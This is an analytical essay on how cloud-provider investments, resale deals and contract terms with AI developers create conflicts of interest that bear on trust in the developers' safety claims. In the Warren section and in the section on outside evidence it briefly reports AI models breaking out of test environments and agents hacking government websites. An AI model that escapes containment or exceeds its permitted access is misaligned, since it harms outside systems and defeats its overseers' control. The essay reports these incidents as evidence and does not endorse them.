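# Conflicts of interest in AI companies' commercial partnerships and trust in their safety claims

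## The deals between cloud providers and AI developers, and what makes a conflict of interest

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Training and running these models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, many of them in data centres owned by cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The three largest cloud providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

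Google owns its AI developer outright. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but for years both have relied on cloud providers for money and computing power, under agreements the industry calls partnerships. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in the two developers, sell them computing power, resell their models to business customers, and build rival models.

Developers are also the main source of information about how dangerous their own models are. They run most of the tests, choose which results to publish, and judge whether a model is safe enough to release. If a partner's money affected that judgement, people outside the companies would have trouble noticing.

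In its 2026 prospectus, the disclosure document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that relying on a few partners and suppliers "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The company was writing about its access to computing power, not its statements on safety. A precise definition of a conflict of interest helps in judging whether the same ties could slant those statements too.

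### What counts as a conflict of interest

In professional ethics, "conflict of interest" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, where it is often an accusation. Medicine has worked out this meaning in detail because doctors and medical researchers have so many financial relationships with drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, published in 2009 by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, is a standard statement. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary interest.

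The primary interest is the purpose that a professional role exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. A secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, such as money, promotion, recognition, or favours for family and students. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one. Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because the committee thought it more corrupting than ambition.

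A conflict of interest exists whether or not it leads to misconduct, and this is the point people most often misunderstand. A researcher who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict from the first day of the drug's trial, before there are any results to distort. For this reason the committee objected to policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, since the contrast suggests that a conflict isn't real until someone has behaved badly. It also pointed to research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that people can be influenced without knowing it, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that someone wasn't influenced.

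The committee gave two reasons for not checking whether a person's judgement was actually distorted. Outsiders can rarely establish an individual's motives, and an institution's are usually even harder to establish. A serious attempt would also be slow and intrusive. Some professionals accept this but reply that others should judge their decisions and ignore their finances. The committee answered that most people affected by a decision can't judge it, and that experts who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. Many decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on each side, so whether other people accept them may depend on whether they trust the person who made them. Even a correct finding may fail to convince people if its author stood to profit from it.

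This reasoning also applies well to AI safety, because whether a model is safe enough to release is often a close call, and outsiders usually don't have full access to the model or the complete test results.

The fit isn't perfect, however. Doctors have a professional duty to put patients first, while company directors ordinarily work for shareholders. One could argue that a developer's primary interest is its investors' return, which leaves nothing for money to corrupt, or that the developer has duties to both its investors and the public. The committee used a separate term, conflict of obligation, for situations like the second, in which either of two duties could fairly come first. Its example was a doctor who must choose between keeping a contagious patient's secret and protecting someone else from infection.

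Developers have publicly said which interest comes first. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange, its chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A company that says this is asking the public to rely on its judgement much as patients rely on a doctor's. The primary interest is then being accurate about how dangerous the models are and acting accordingly, and the secondary interest is the money, computing power and sales that the partnerships bring.

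### Reassuring claims, warnings and commitments

A safety claim is any public statement by a developer about how dangerous its models are or how well it controls the danger. A financial interest may affect different kinds of claims in different ways.

A reassuring claim is a statement that a model or a practice is safe enough. Such claims let the developer release a model, let its partners resell it and make investors more comfortable, so the worry is that developers will understate danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future) only briefly, treated the problem of models pursuing unintended goals mostly as routine, and played down the danger "quite a lot". This is one reader's judgement, and a change of emphasis is weaker evidence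 than a false statement. But investors can sue over serious risks that a prospectus leaves out, so one would expect the company to err towards caution there.

A warning is a statement that AI is dangerous or may become so. A developer could have financial reasons to issue warnings or to withhold them. A warning might scare off customers, invite regulation, or annoy a partner that is trying to sell the model. It might also advertise how powerful the model is and make the developer look responsible. In *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Beatrice Nolan of Fortune attributed Anthropic's popularity with business customers partly to its focus on safety. Nolan gave no data for this, but if it is right, we can't assume that a developer's warnings always cost it money.

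A safety commitment is a promise about future conduct, such as testing every model before release or pausing if a model crosses a set limit, so nobody can call it true or false when the developer makes it. Keeping the promise may cost the developer far more than making it, so financial pressure matters most when a release is due and the tests have gone badly. That pressure can also lead a developer to write loopholes into the commitment.

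On the day of the listing, Amodei warned of misuse, economic disruption and the possible loss of control over AI, and promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. The prospectus was more guarded, at least as Mowshowitz read it, because Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The two positions are compatible, because a company can hold back one unsafe model without agreeing to slow down in general. But someone who heard only Amodei's statement might think that Anthropic had promised more than it had.

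### How a partnership works, step by step

The fullest public account of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents. The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Filings and announcements cover later events.

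First, the cloud provider invests in the AI developer. Amazon agreed in 2023 to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic and announced another $4 billion in November 2024 (Amazon, 2024). Much of the money came as convertible notes, loans that the lender can later exchange for shares at a price set in advance. For Amazon's and Google's notes, that price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), while investors in the public offering paid $83.

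Second, the developer promises to spend a set sum on the provider's computers. According to press reports that FTC staff cite, Anthropic promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion over five years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, the same sum that Amazon had agreed to invest. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by the time of the study, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. The staff call this circular spending because an investor's money returns to it as payment for its own services, so to a large extent the provider is investing computing power instead of cash.

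Circular spending also limits what the provider can lose. One provider reasoned in an internal document that it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. The staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one company had said publicly that the two were separate matters negotiated by separate teams. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment.

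The word "circular", meaning that a developer pays its partner with money the partner invested, fits the early deals better than the current ones. By late 2026 Anthropic had promised Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036, several times what Amazon had invested. Most of that money will have to come from customers and other investors. Anthropic now needs fast-growing sales to pay Amazon, which puts it under more commercial pressure than returning Amazon's own money would.

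Third, the developer builds its models around the provider's hardware. In the 2024 deal, Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner and agreed to train its largest models on Amazon's Trainium chips, which it was also helping to design. Only Amazon's cloud offers these chips, and software written for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another, so leaving a provider takes time as well as money. For example, FTC staff pointed to changes in OpenAI's public code that suggest it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership.

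Fourth, the provider resells the models. Amazon offers Claude on Bedrock, a service through which businesses can use models from several developers. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee, and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), which draws on the public prospectus. Reuters calculated that the fee came to about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. Sales through cloud providers made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, cloud providers were responsible for collecting 60% of the money that customers owed Anthropic.

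Fifth, the provider competes with the developer. Amazon sells its own Nova models, Microsoft its Phi models and Google its Gemini models, all on the same platforms that carry their partners' products. Anthropic's prospectus described the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warned that they might favour their own models, and that they could see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which might affect how much computing power they gave it and how hard they promoted Claude. A partner with that much leverage could put pressure on a developer over safety decisions without any contractual right over them. Anthropic described the competition as a business risk and did not say that any partner had used its position in this way.

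Investors can also report gains before a developer pays any dividend. Accounting rules require companies to update the recorded value of some investments when the market price changes, and Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, as Nolan reported. Investments can also reduce profit. Microsoft took $3.1 billion off its net income in one quarter of 2025 to account for OpenAI's losses, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. A cloud provider therefore has a direct interest in the value other investors place on a developer, which bad news about safety could lower.

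### What the contracts give the cloud provider

The agency's documents also describe the rights that come with the investments, which in several partnerships include a share of the developer's revenue as well as a share of ownership. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is the best documented. Under terms the companies revised in April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its product revenue until 2030, up to a cap, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. This includes sales through Amazon's or Google's cloud, so Microsoft profits from nearly every OpenAI sale.

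FTC staff found that at least one partnership lets the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and that at least one gives the provider advance notice of important decisions. They said these rights varied in how much they could affect daily operations and in how much companies had used them.

Board seats can also create conflicts of interest. Microsoft had an observer seat at OpenAI, which let it attend board meetings without voting, and gave it up in 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and described regular stakeholder meetings, partly to strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". The investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Amazon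 has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

The parity clause is the contract term that comes closest to a safety decision. One provider asked its partner for equal treatment on features, prices, marketing and sales staff pay, but its core request was that new models reach its cloud at the same time as the developer's own service. In at least one partnership, the contract in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its direct customers.

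FTC staff treated this as a question about competition. It could matter for safety as well, though this is an inference and not one of their findings. A cautious developer might want to offer a powerful new model only on its own service at first, where it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it quickly. A parity clause like this one would rule that out. It wouldn't stop the developer from holding the model back from everyone, but that is a much more expensive form of caution. OpenAI still works under a similar rule. The April 2026 revision lets it sell through any cloud provider, but it must launch its products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, first. (The same revision removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.)

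Partners also learn a lot about each other. At least one agreement provides for the companies to exchange engineers, who may spend most of their time working inside the other company. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue. Another provider described its partnership as a bridge until its own models became competitive, and at least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's. In a summary of the study, the FTC described the cloud companies as holding a "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant", and listed the advantages they might gain from it as a question for further work.

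A cloud provider with engineers working inside an AI developer may be among the few outsiders able to tell whether a reassuring safety claim is true, but it is also among those with the most to lose from saying the claim is false.

The study covered only five companies and three partnerships, and its documents end in September 2024. The published version often hides which partnership has which term, so "at least one" may mean one of the three or all of them. The findings are the staff's, not the commissioners', and the staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Most importantly, the study was about competition. The agency asked for documents on influence over product launches, prices, access and hiring, but asked nothing about safety testing or public statements about risk. The study wasn't looking for cases of partners using their rights to change safety claims, and it found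 none.

### Who has invested in whom

The three partnerships in the FTC's study involved about $24 billion of investment. The sums have since grown several times over, and some of the newer money arrives only if the developer meets conditions. The table shows where the deals stood after Anthropic's listing in November 2026.

| Cloud provider | Developer | Invested or announced | Still conditional | Source |
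|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | About $18 billion since 2023 | Up to $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments that depend on computing-capacity milestones | Hindustan Times; NDTV Profit |
| Google | Anthropic | At least $23 billion: about $3 billion by late 2025, $10 billion in April 2026 and $10 billion at the listing | $10 billion to $20 billion, dependent on milestones | NDTV Profit; Nolan; Infobae |
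| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion committed in late 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | Not separated out in this total | Nolan |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75 billion since 2019 | None in this total | NDTV Profit |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion, public by April 2026 | Not separated out in this total | Digital Today |

Sources differ on two of the figures. Some accounts say Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion to come, where the table has $18 billion and $15 billion. Both versions add up to $33 billion, so most likely one $5 billion instalment had moved from promised to paid. Google's remaining commitment is less clear. In April 2026 it promised up to $30 billion on top of an immediate $10 billion. Infobae counted the $10 billion purchase at the listing towards that promise, which would leave $20 billion. But according to NDTV Profit, the October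 filing showed only $20 billion of notes still available before that purchase, which would leave $10 billion.

In return for this money, Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, both in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would rise to 23.8% if it converted all of its remaining notes, but a contractual limit on its ownership currently prevents this. At the offer price, each company's holding was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, with a stake of about 27% worth some $135 billion.

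Chip suppliers have also invested. Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. At the listing, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC joined Alphabet and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

These holdings are enormous, but small relative to the providers' total value. Just before the listing, Asianet Newsable estimated that Amazon's stake in Anthropic equalled about 5% of Amazon's market value, and Google's about 4% of Alphabet's. But Anthropic gets nearly half of its revenue through the cloud companies and much of its computing power from them. If a dispute over safety put a partnership at risk, the developer would have far more to lose than the provider.

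Amazon is the only one of the three that has promised tens of billions of dollars to each of two rival developers. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, answered questions about this at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026. According to Digital Today, he said that the overlap was not a problem, that AWS had always worked with companies it also competed against, and that it kept to a principle of not giving itself an unfair advantage. A long history of managing conflicts well is a reason to expect good behaviour, but by the medical committee's definition the conflict remains, because the circumstances that create the risk are still there.

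Garman was also answering a narrower question: whether Amazon would treat OpenAI and Anthropic fairly as competitors. An investor with money in both has less reason to favour one and more reason to want businesses to keep buying AI in general. It might welcome a warning from one developer that made the other look careless, but a warning that made customers doubt both would be bad for its whole portfolio.

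## The case that commercial ties distort safety claims

Some critics say frontier AI developers play down the danger of their models because investors need products to sell. Others say the developers play it up, because a frightening product sounds powerful and because alarmed governments may write rules that cheaper rivals can't afford to follow. Both groups believe money slants what the companies say, and a few critics make both accusations.

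### How money could make developers too reassuring

OpenAI and Anthropic have to grow very fast to justify their investors' money and to pay for the computing power they have promised to buy. According to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), growth depends on frequent releases because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when a newer model appears. A developer therefore has little time to earn back what it spent on each model.

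The developer usually judges its own model before each release, which can produce overly reassuring claims even if nobody lies. Staff who interpret the test results and know that a delay will be expensive may settle one close call after another in favour of release without noticing the pattern. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers should test their own models because they often understand them best, but that there is an inherent tension when one organisation both creates a technology and certifies its safety.

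Economists would add that a developer doesn't bear all the harm of being wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by international experts, notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them. Companies that spend heavily on prevention may also fall behind faster competitors.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates for everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the provider's position when other businesses build on their models. Tsoy analyses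 spending, not public statements, but a company that has spent too little on safety and still wants to sell its model has an obvious reason to call the model safe.

Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the AI Now Institute, a US nonprofit, applied this kind of reasoning to Amazon's first investment in Anthropic in 2023. Until then, Amazon had offered models from several developers without taking a large stake in any of them. Vipra predicted that Anthropic would struggle to avoid Amazon's influence. The companies had presented the deal as a way to expand access to safe AI products, but Vipra thought it showed that "productization has taken over", meaning that turning research into products now came first. Anthropic has since come to depend more on cloud providers for its sales. This dependence makes influence easier, but it doesn't show that Amazon has changed anything Anthropic says about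 safety.

Amodei acknowledged this kind of pressure in 2025, when he wrote about whether to take money from Gulf states and said that the prospect of further investment could give investors some soft power over the company. He proposed to accept whatever money came without conditions and hold firm if investors asked for more. An essay that circulated among AI safety workers in December 2025 rejected that assurance, arguing mainly that Anthropic's leaders had already softened earlier promises under competitive pressure, and that staff should regard the company as untrustworthy unless it adopted much stronger governance. The essay is advocacy and relies partly on anonymous accounts, so it is better evidence of how some former sympathisers see Anthropic than of what happened inside it.

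### Warren's letter

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, applied the argument to Anthropic's stock market listing. In a letter to Amodei on 27 October 2026, she objected that the company was warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*. She argued that the new money would speed up development of the technology it was warning about, and quoted Amodei's statement that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks worse.

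Warren found it "difficult to trust existing safety tests" after models from several developers, including Anthropic, broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems. The letter requested answers to ten questions by 3 November. The questions covered Anthropic's ties to partners such as Amazon and the chip company Broadcom, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). On 18 November, the day before trading began, Warren said that Anthropic had failed to answer for the risk to Americans' retirement savings and the financial system.

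The letter does not fit well with the idea that Anthropic hides danger, since Warren took the most alarming passages from Anthropic's own prospectus. She objected that the company disclosed the danger and carried on. She also drew attention to a new group with money at stake, people saving for retirement. Stock index providers dropped their waiting periods for newly listed companies in 2026, so funds that track those indexes must buy the shares quickly, and many Americans hold such funds in their retirement accounts. Bad news about safety can now cost those people money too. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Common Dreams that the same funds already own Anthropic's suppliers.

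### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. In a resignation post on X that drew more than 115 million views, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that could improve itself.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. Coxon wanted the laboratories to coordinate, and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics'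 *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

He wrote that executives and senior researchers may sound measured in public while expressing greater fear in private, CTech reported. Two Anthropic researchers then supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

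A customer who knew Anthropic only from its product pages might be shocked by this. But Hubinger and Marks wrote under their own names while working there, and the prospectus mentioned existential risk a few weeks later. If the company's public statements are too calm, the problem seems to be emphasis more than secrecy.

Coxon's finances make him a useful witness. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, which is a conflict of interest by the medical committee's definition, but he criticised OpenAI too.

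Coxon, the best-known insider to make this argument, also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models' break-ins, which is evidence against this argument. Anthropic responded to Coxon's resignation by calling for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

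### How warnings could be good for business

Sceptics think that a company can gain by calling its own product dangerous, partly because the warning makes the product sound powerful. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), they see talk of a threat to humanity as an attempt to make the companies' products "seem all-powerful". For example, Anthropic said that its Mythos model might be able to break widely used internet encryption, and at first gave it only to selected partners, according to Asianet Newsable. Restricting access was a safety measure, but by explaining it, Anthropic also told potential customers that the model was extraordinarily capable.

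Safety warnings may also appeal to investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the two companies' calls for caution seemed meant to win favour with investors before their share sales. He argued that if the largest developers look like the safest bet, they can attract capital and deals with companies such as Nvidia and Google, which profit by supplying the computing power. Smaller competitors then find it harder to grow. Rolfes was inferring a motive from who stands to gain, and cited no investor who had bought shares because of a warning.

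The most common version of this case is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, an idea then common among Trump officials, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

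Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei answered Baker in a post on X, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many regulations it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. Sacks responded that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait for approval while Chinese competitors went ahead.

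If Amodei's description is right, it answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, because a rule can't burden a company it exempts. Kahn added that regulation can favour big companies slightly and still be worthwhile. Large restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Sacks, however, also worried about who would control the most powerful models. He thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize", and exempting small companies doesn't resolve that concern.

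Some critics object mainly that AI companies' warnings about catastrophic risks draw attention away from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than questions about the environmental impact of data centres, mass surveillance, hacking incidents and AI in warfare. Militaries already use these systems to kill people, Shoker said. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on existing harms, including everyday errors by chatbots.

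This argument is about attention, so it could be right even if the extinction risk is real. It is weakest on hacking, because Warren, Coxon and Marks all used the recent break-ins as evidence for their larger fears, and those fears probably brought the break-ins more attention.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor and former Meta executive, argued that the developers' fearmongering has slowed the adoption of AI and damaged public trust, and that it will instead benefit Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those companies can tell governments that AI needs identity checks, monitoring and audit trails, which only a few large firms can supply at scale. He warned that AI could then turn from an open technology into an oligopoly.

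Palihapitiya's argument matters for partnerships because a cloud provider could profit from a developer's warnings even when they hurt the developer's business. But he was predicting what cloud providers could do, and he gave no example of one encouraging a partner to sound alarmed.

Warnings can also hurt business in ways that the sceptics tend to leave out. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described an admission that the company "might cause the end of civilization" as "a doozy of a risk factor" in a share sale. Baker complained that Amodei's statements were turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. Baker and Sacks could both be right, because a warning might shrink the market for everyone and still give one company a larger share of it. The net effect on that company's sales is then uncertain, and none of these critics has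 measured it.

### Competition from open-weight models

The argument about rivals is strongest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, modify it and run it on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell closed models, which customers can use only through the company or its partners. A free model that is nearly as good as a company's paid one is a serious threat to its business.

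By mid-2026 many customers were already using free open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of business queries, leaving the hardest 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. A September report by Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones.

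That summer, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that one OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that American developers wanted a slower pace just as Chinese models undercut their prices. She told Tom's Hardware that the companies had both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

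Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, made a similar case in the same article. He said OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting protection from competitors, and are vulnerable to cheaper models just as they seek money from the public. He said governments should not allow them to form "a safety cartel" and that public bodies should set the rules instead, pointing to the European Union's AI Act as an example. But he also said that many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held".

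In July 2026 Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company was not advocating a ban on open-weight models. It wanted controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed". Some opponents would reject even a lighter rule. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz described people who saw a bill as "killing open source" even when it restricted only the closed frontier laboratories.

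Closed and open-weight models differ in safety. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block accounts or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. People have made modified copies of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that their public availability makes misuse hard to prevent.

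The same difference explains why identical tests could favour closed companies. If a test asks whether people can misuse a model after release, open models will tend to do worse, because their developers can't add protections later. A regulator would have a good safety reason to apply the test, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have a good commercial reason to support it. Knowing that they would profit from the test doesn't help much in deciding whether it is sensible. It would help more to know whether they would accept equally strict rules on risks where closed models do worse, such as secrecy about training or concentration of power.

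Cloud providers have a different interest, since they can earn money by renting out computers for open models as well as closed ones. Microsoft and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, signed an open letter in July supporting open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI also signed it. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether such support was genuine, and it can be suspected of serving commercial interests just as warnings can. But the letter makes it harder to argue that Anthropic warns about open models to please its investors, since two of the largest signed it.

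### What evidence would separate the two accusations

If developers play down danger, their staff should be more worried in private than the company is in public, outsiders should keep finding problems that the company missed or left out, and promises should weaken as they become expensive to keep. If developers exaggerate danger, their staff should be less worried than the company's public statements suggest, the company's warnings should focus on rivals' products, and its support for regulation should fade when the rules would hurt it.

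The clearest test so far is what staff say, and it suggests the warnings are sincere. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks expressed at least as much concern as Anthropic's official statements do. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". People who fear AI may be especially likely to join Anthropic, so their fears don't prove much about the risk itself. Sincere people can also choose which fears to publicise, so commercial interests may still affect which warnings the public hears most often.

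Outsiders' discoveries offer some support for the idea that companies are too reassuring, but they don't prove it. In September 2026 Transluce, an independent laboratory that evaluates AI models, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. Developers can miss problems without hiding anything, so a case like this would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had known and kept quiet.

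Either insincerity or competitive pressure could explain why a company weakens a safety promise. When Anthropic amended a core principle of its safety policy, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, to show that it was "open for business". On that reading, Anthropic exaggerated its caution while that was profitable and loosened its rules when they became costly. But competitive pressure could also explain the change if Anthropic had been sincere all along. The evidence about regulation is just as mixed. Amodei says his proposals are hardest on companies like his own, but the December 2025 essay argued that Anthropic had privately lobbied to weaken laws that would have bound it.

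The same developer might exaggerate what future AI could do and understate the faults in the model it is selling today. These two messages support each other, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more important it seems for the most careful company to build it first. In one week of June 2026, Amodei called for binding regulation and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares.

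Warnings can also reassure people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs an advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. People hear that the companies understand the danger and conclude that somebody is dealing with it. If Kokotajlo is right, a warning can serve a company's interests without being exaggerated.

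One statement can't both overstate and understate the same risk. If a critic treats every warning as advertising and every reassurance as a cover-up, nothing a developer says could contradict the critic's theory. Such a critic needs other evidence, such as internal documents, outside tests or the developer's conduct when caution is expensive.

### Why a motive doesn't show that a claim is false

If Anthropic profited every time Amodei said that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, the truth of his claim would still depend on biology and on what the models can do, and experts could test it without knowing anything about Anthropic's finances. But a motive changes how much weight a statement deserves from people who can't check it.

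An invented example shows how much commercial pressure could weaken a safety claim as evidence. Suppose outsiders think a new model is 80% likely to be safe before its developer says anything. A careful developer with no money at stake would call the model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After hearing that developer's reassurance, outsiders should be about 97% confident that the model is safe. Now suppose commercial pressure makes the developer call an unsafe model safe 60% of the time instead of 10%. The same reassurance should then raise outsiders' confidence only to about 86%. If the developer would call the model safe whether or not it was, their confidence should stay at 80%.

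At worst, a biased safety claim is useless as evidence, but it gives people no reason to think the model less safe than they did before. Likewise, if a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, outsiders can ignore the warning, but they have no reason to think the danger any smaller than before. However, if a company usually publishes good test results, its silence about a particular test is some evidence that the result was bad.

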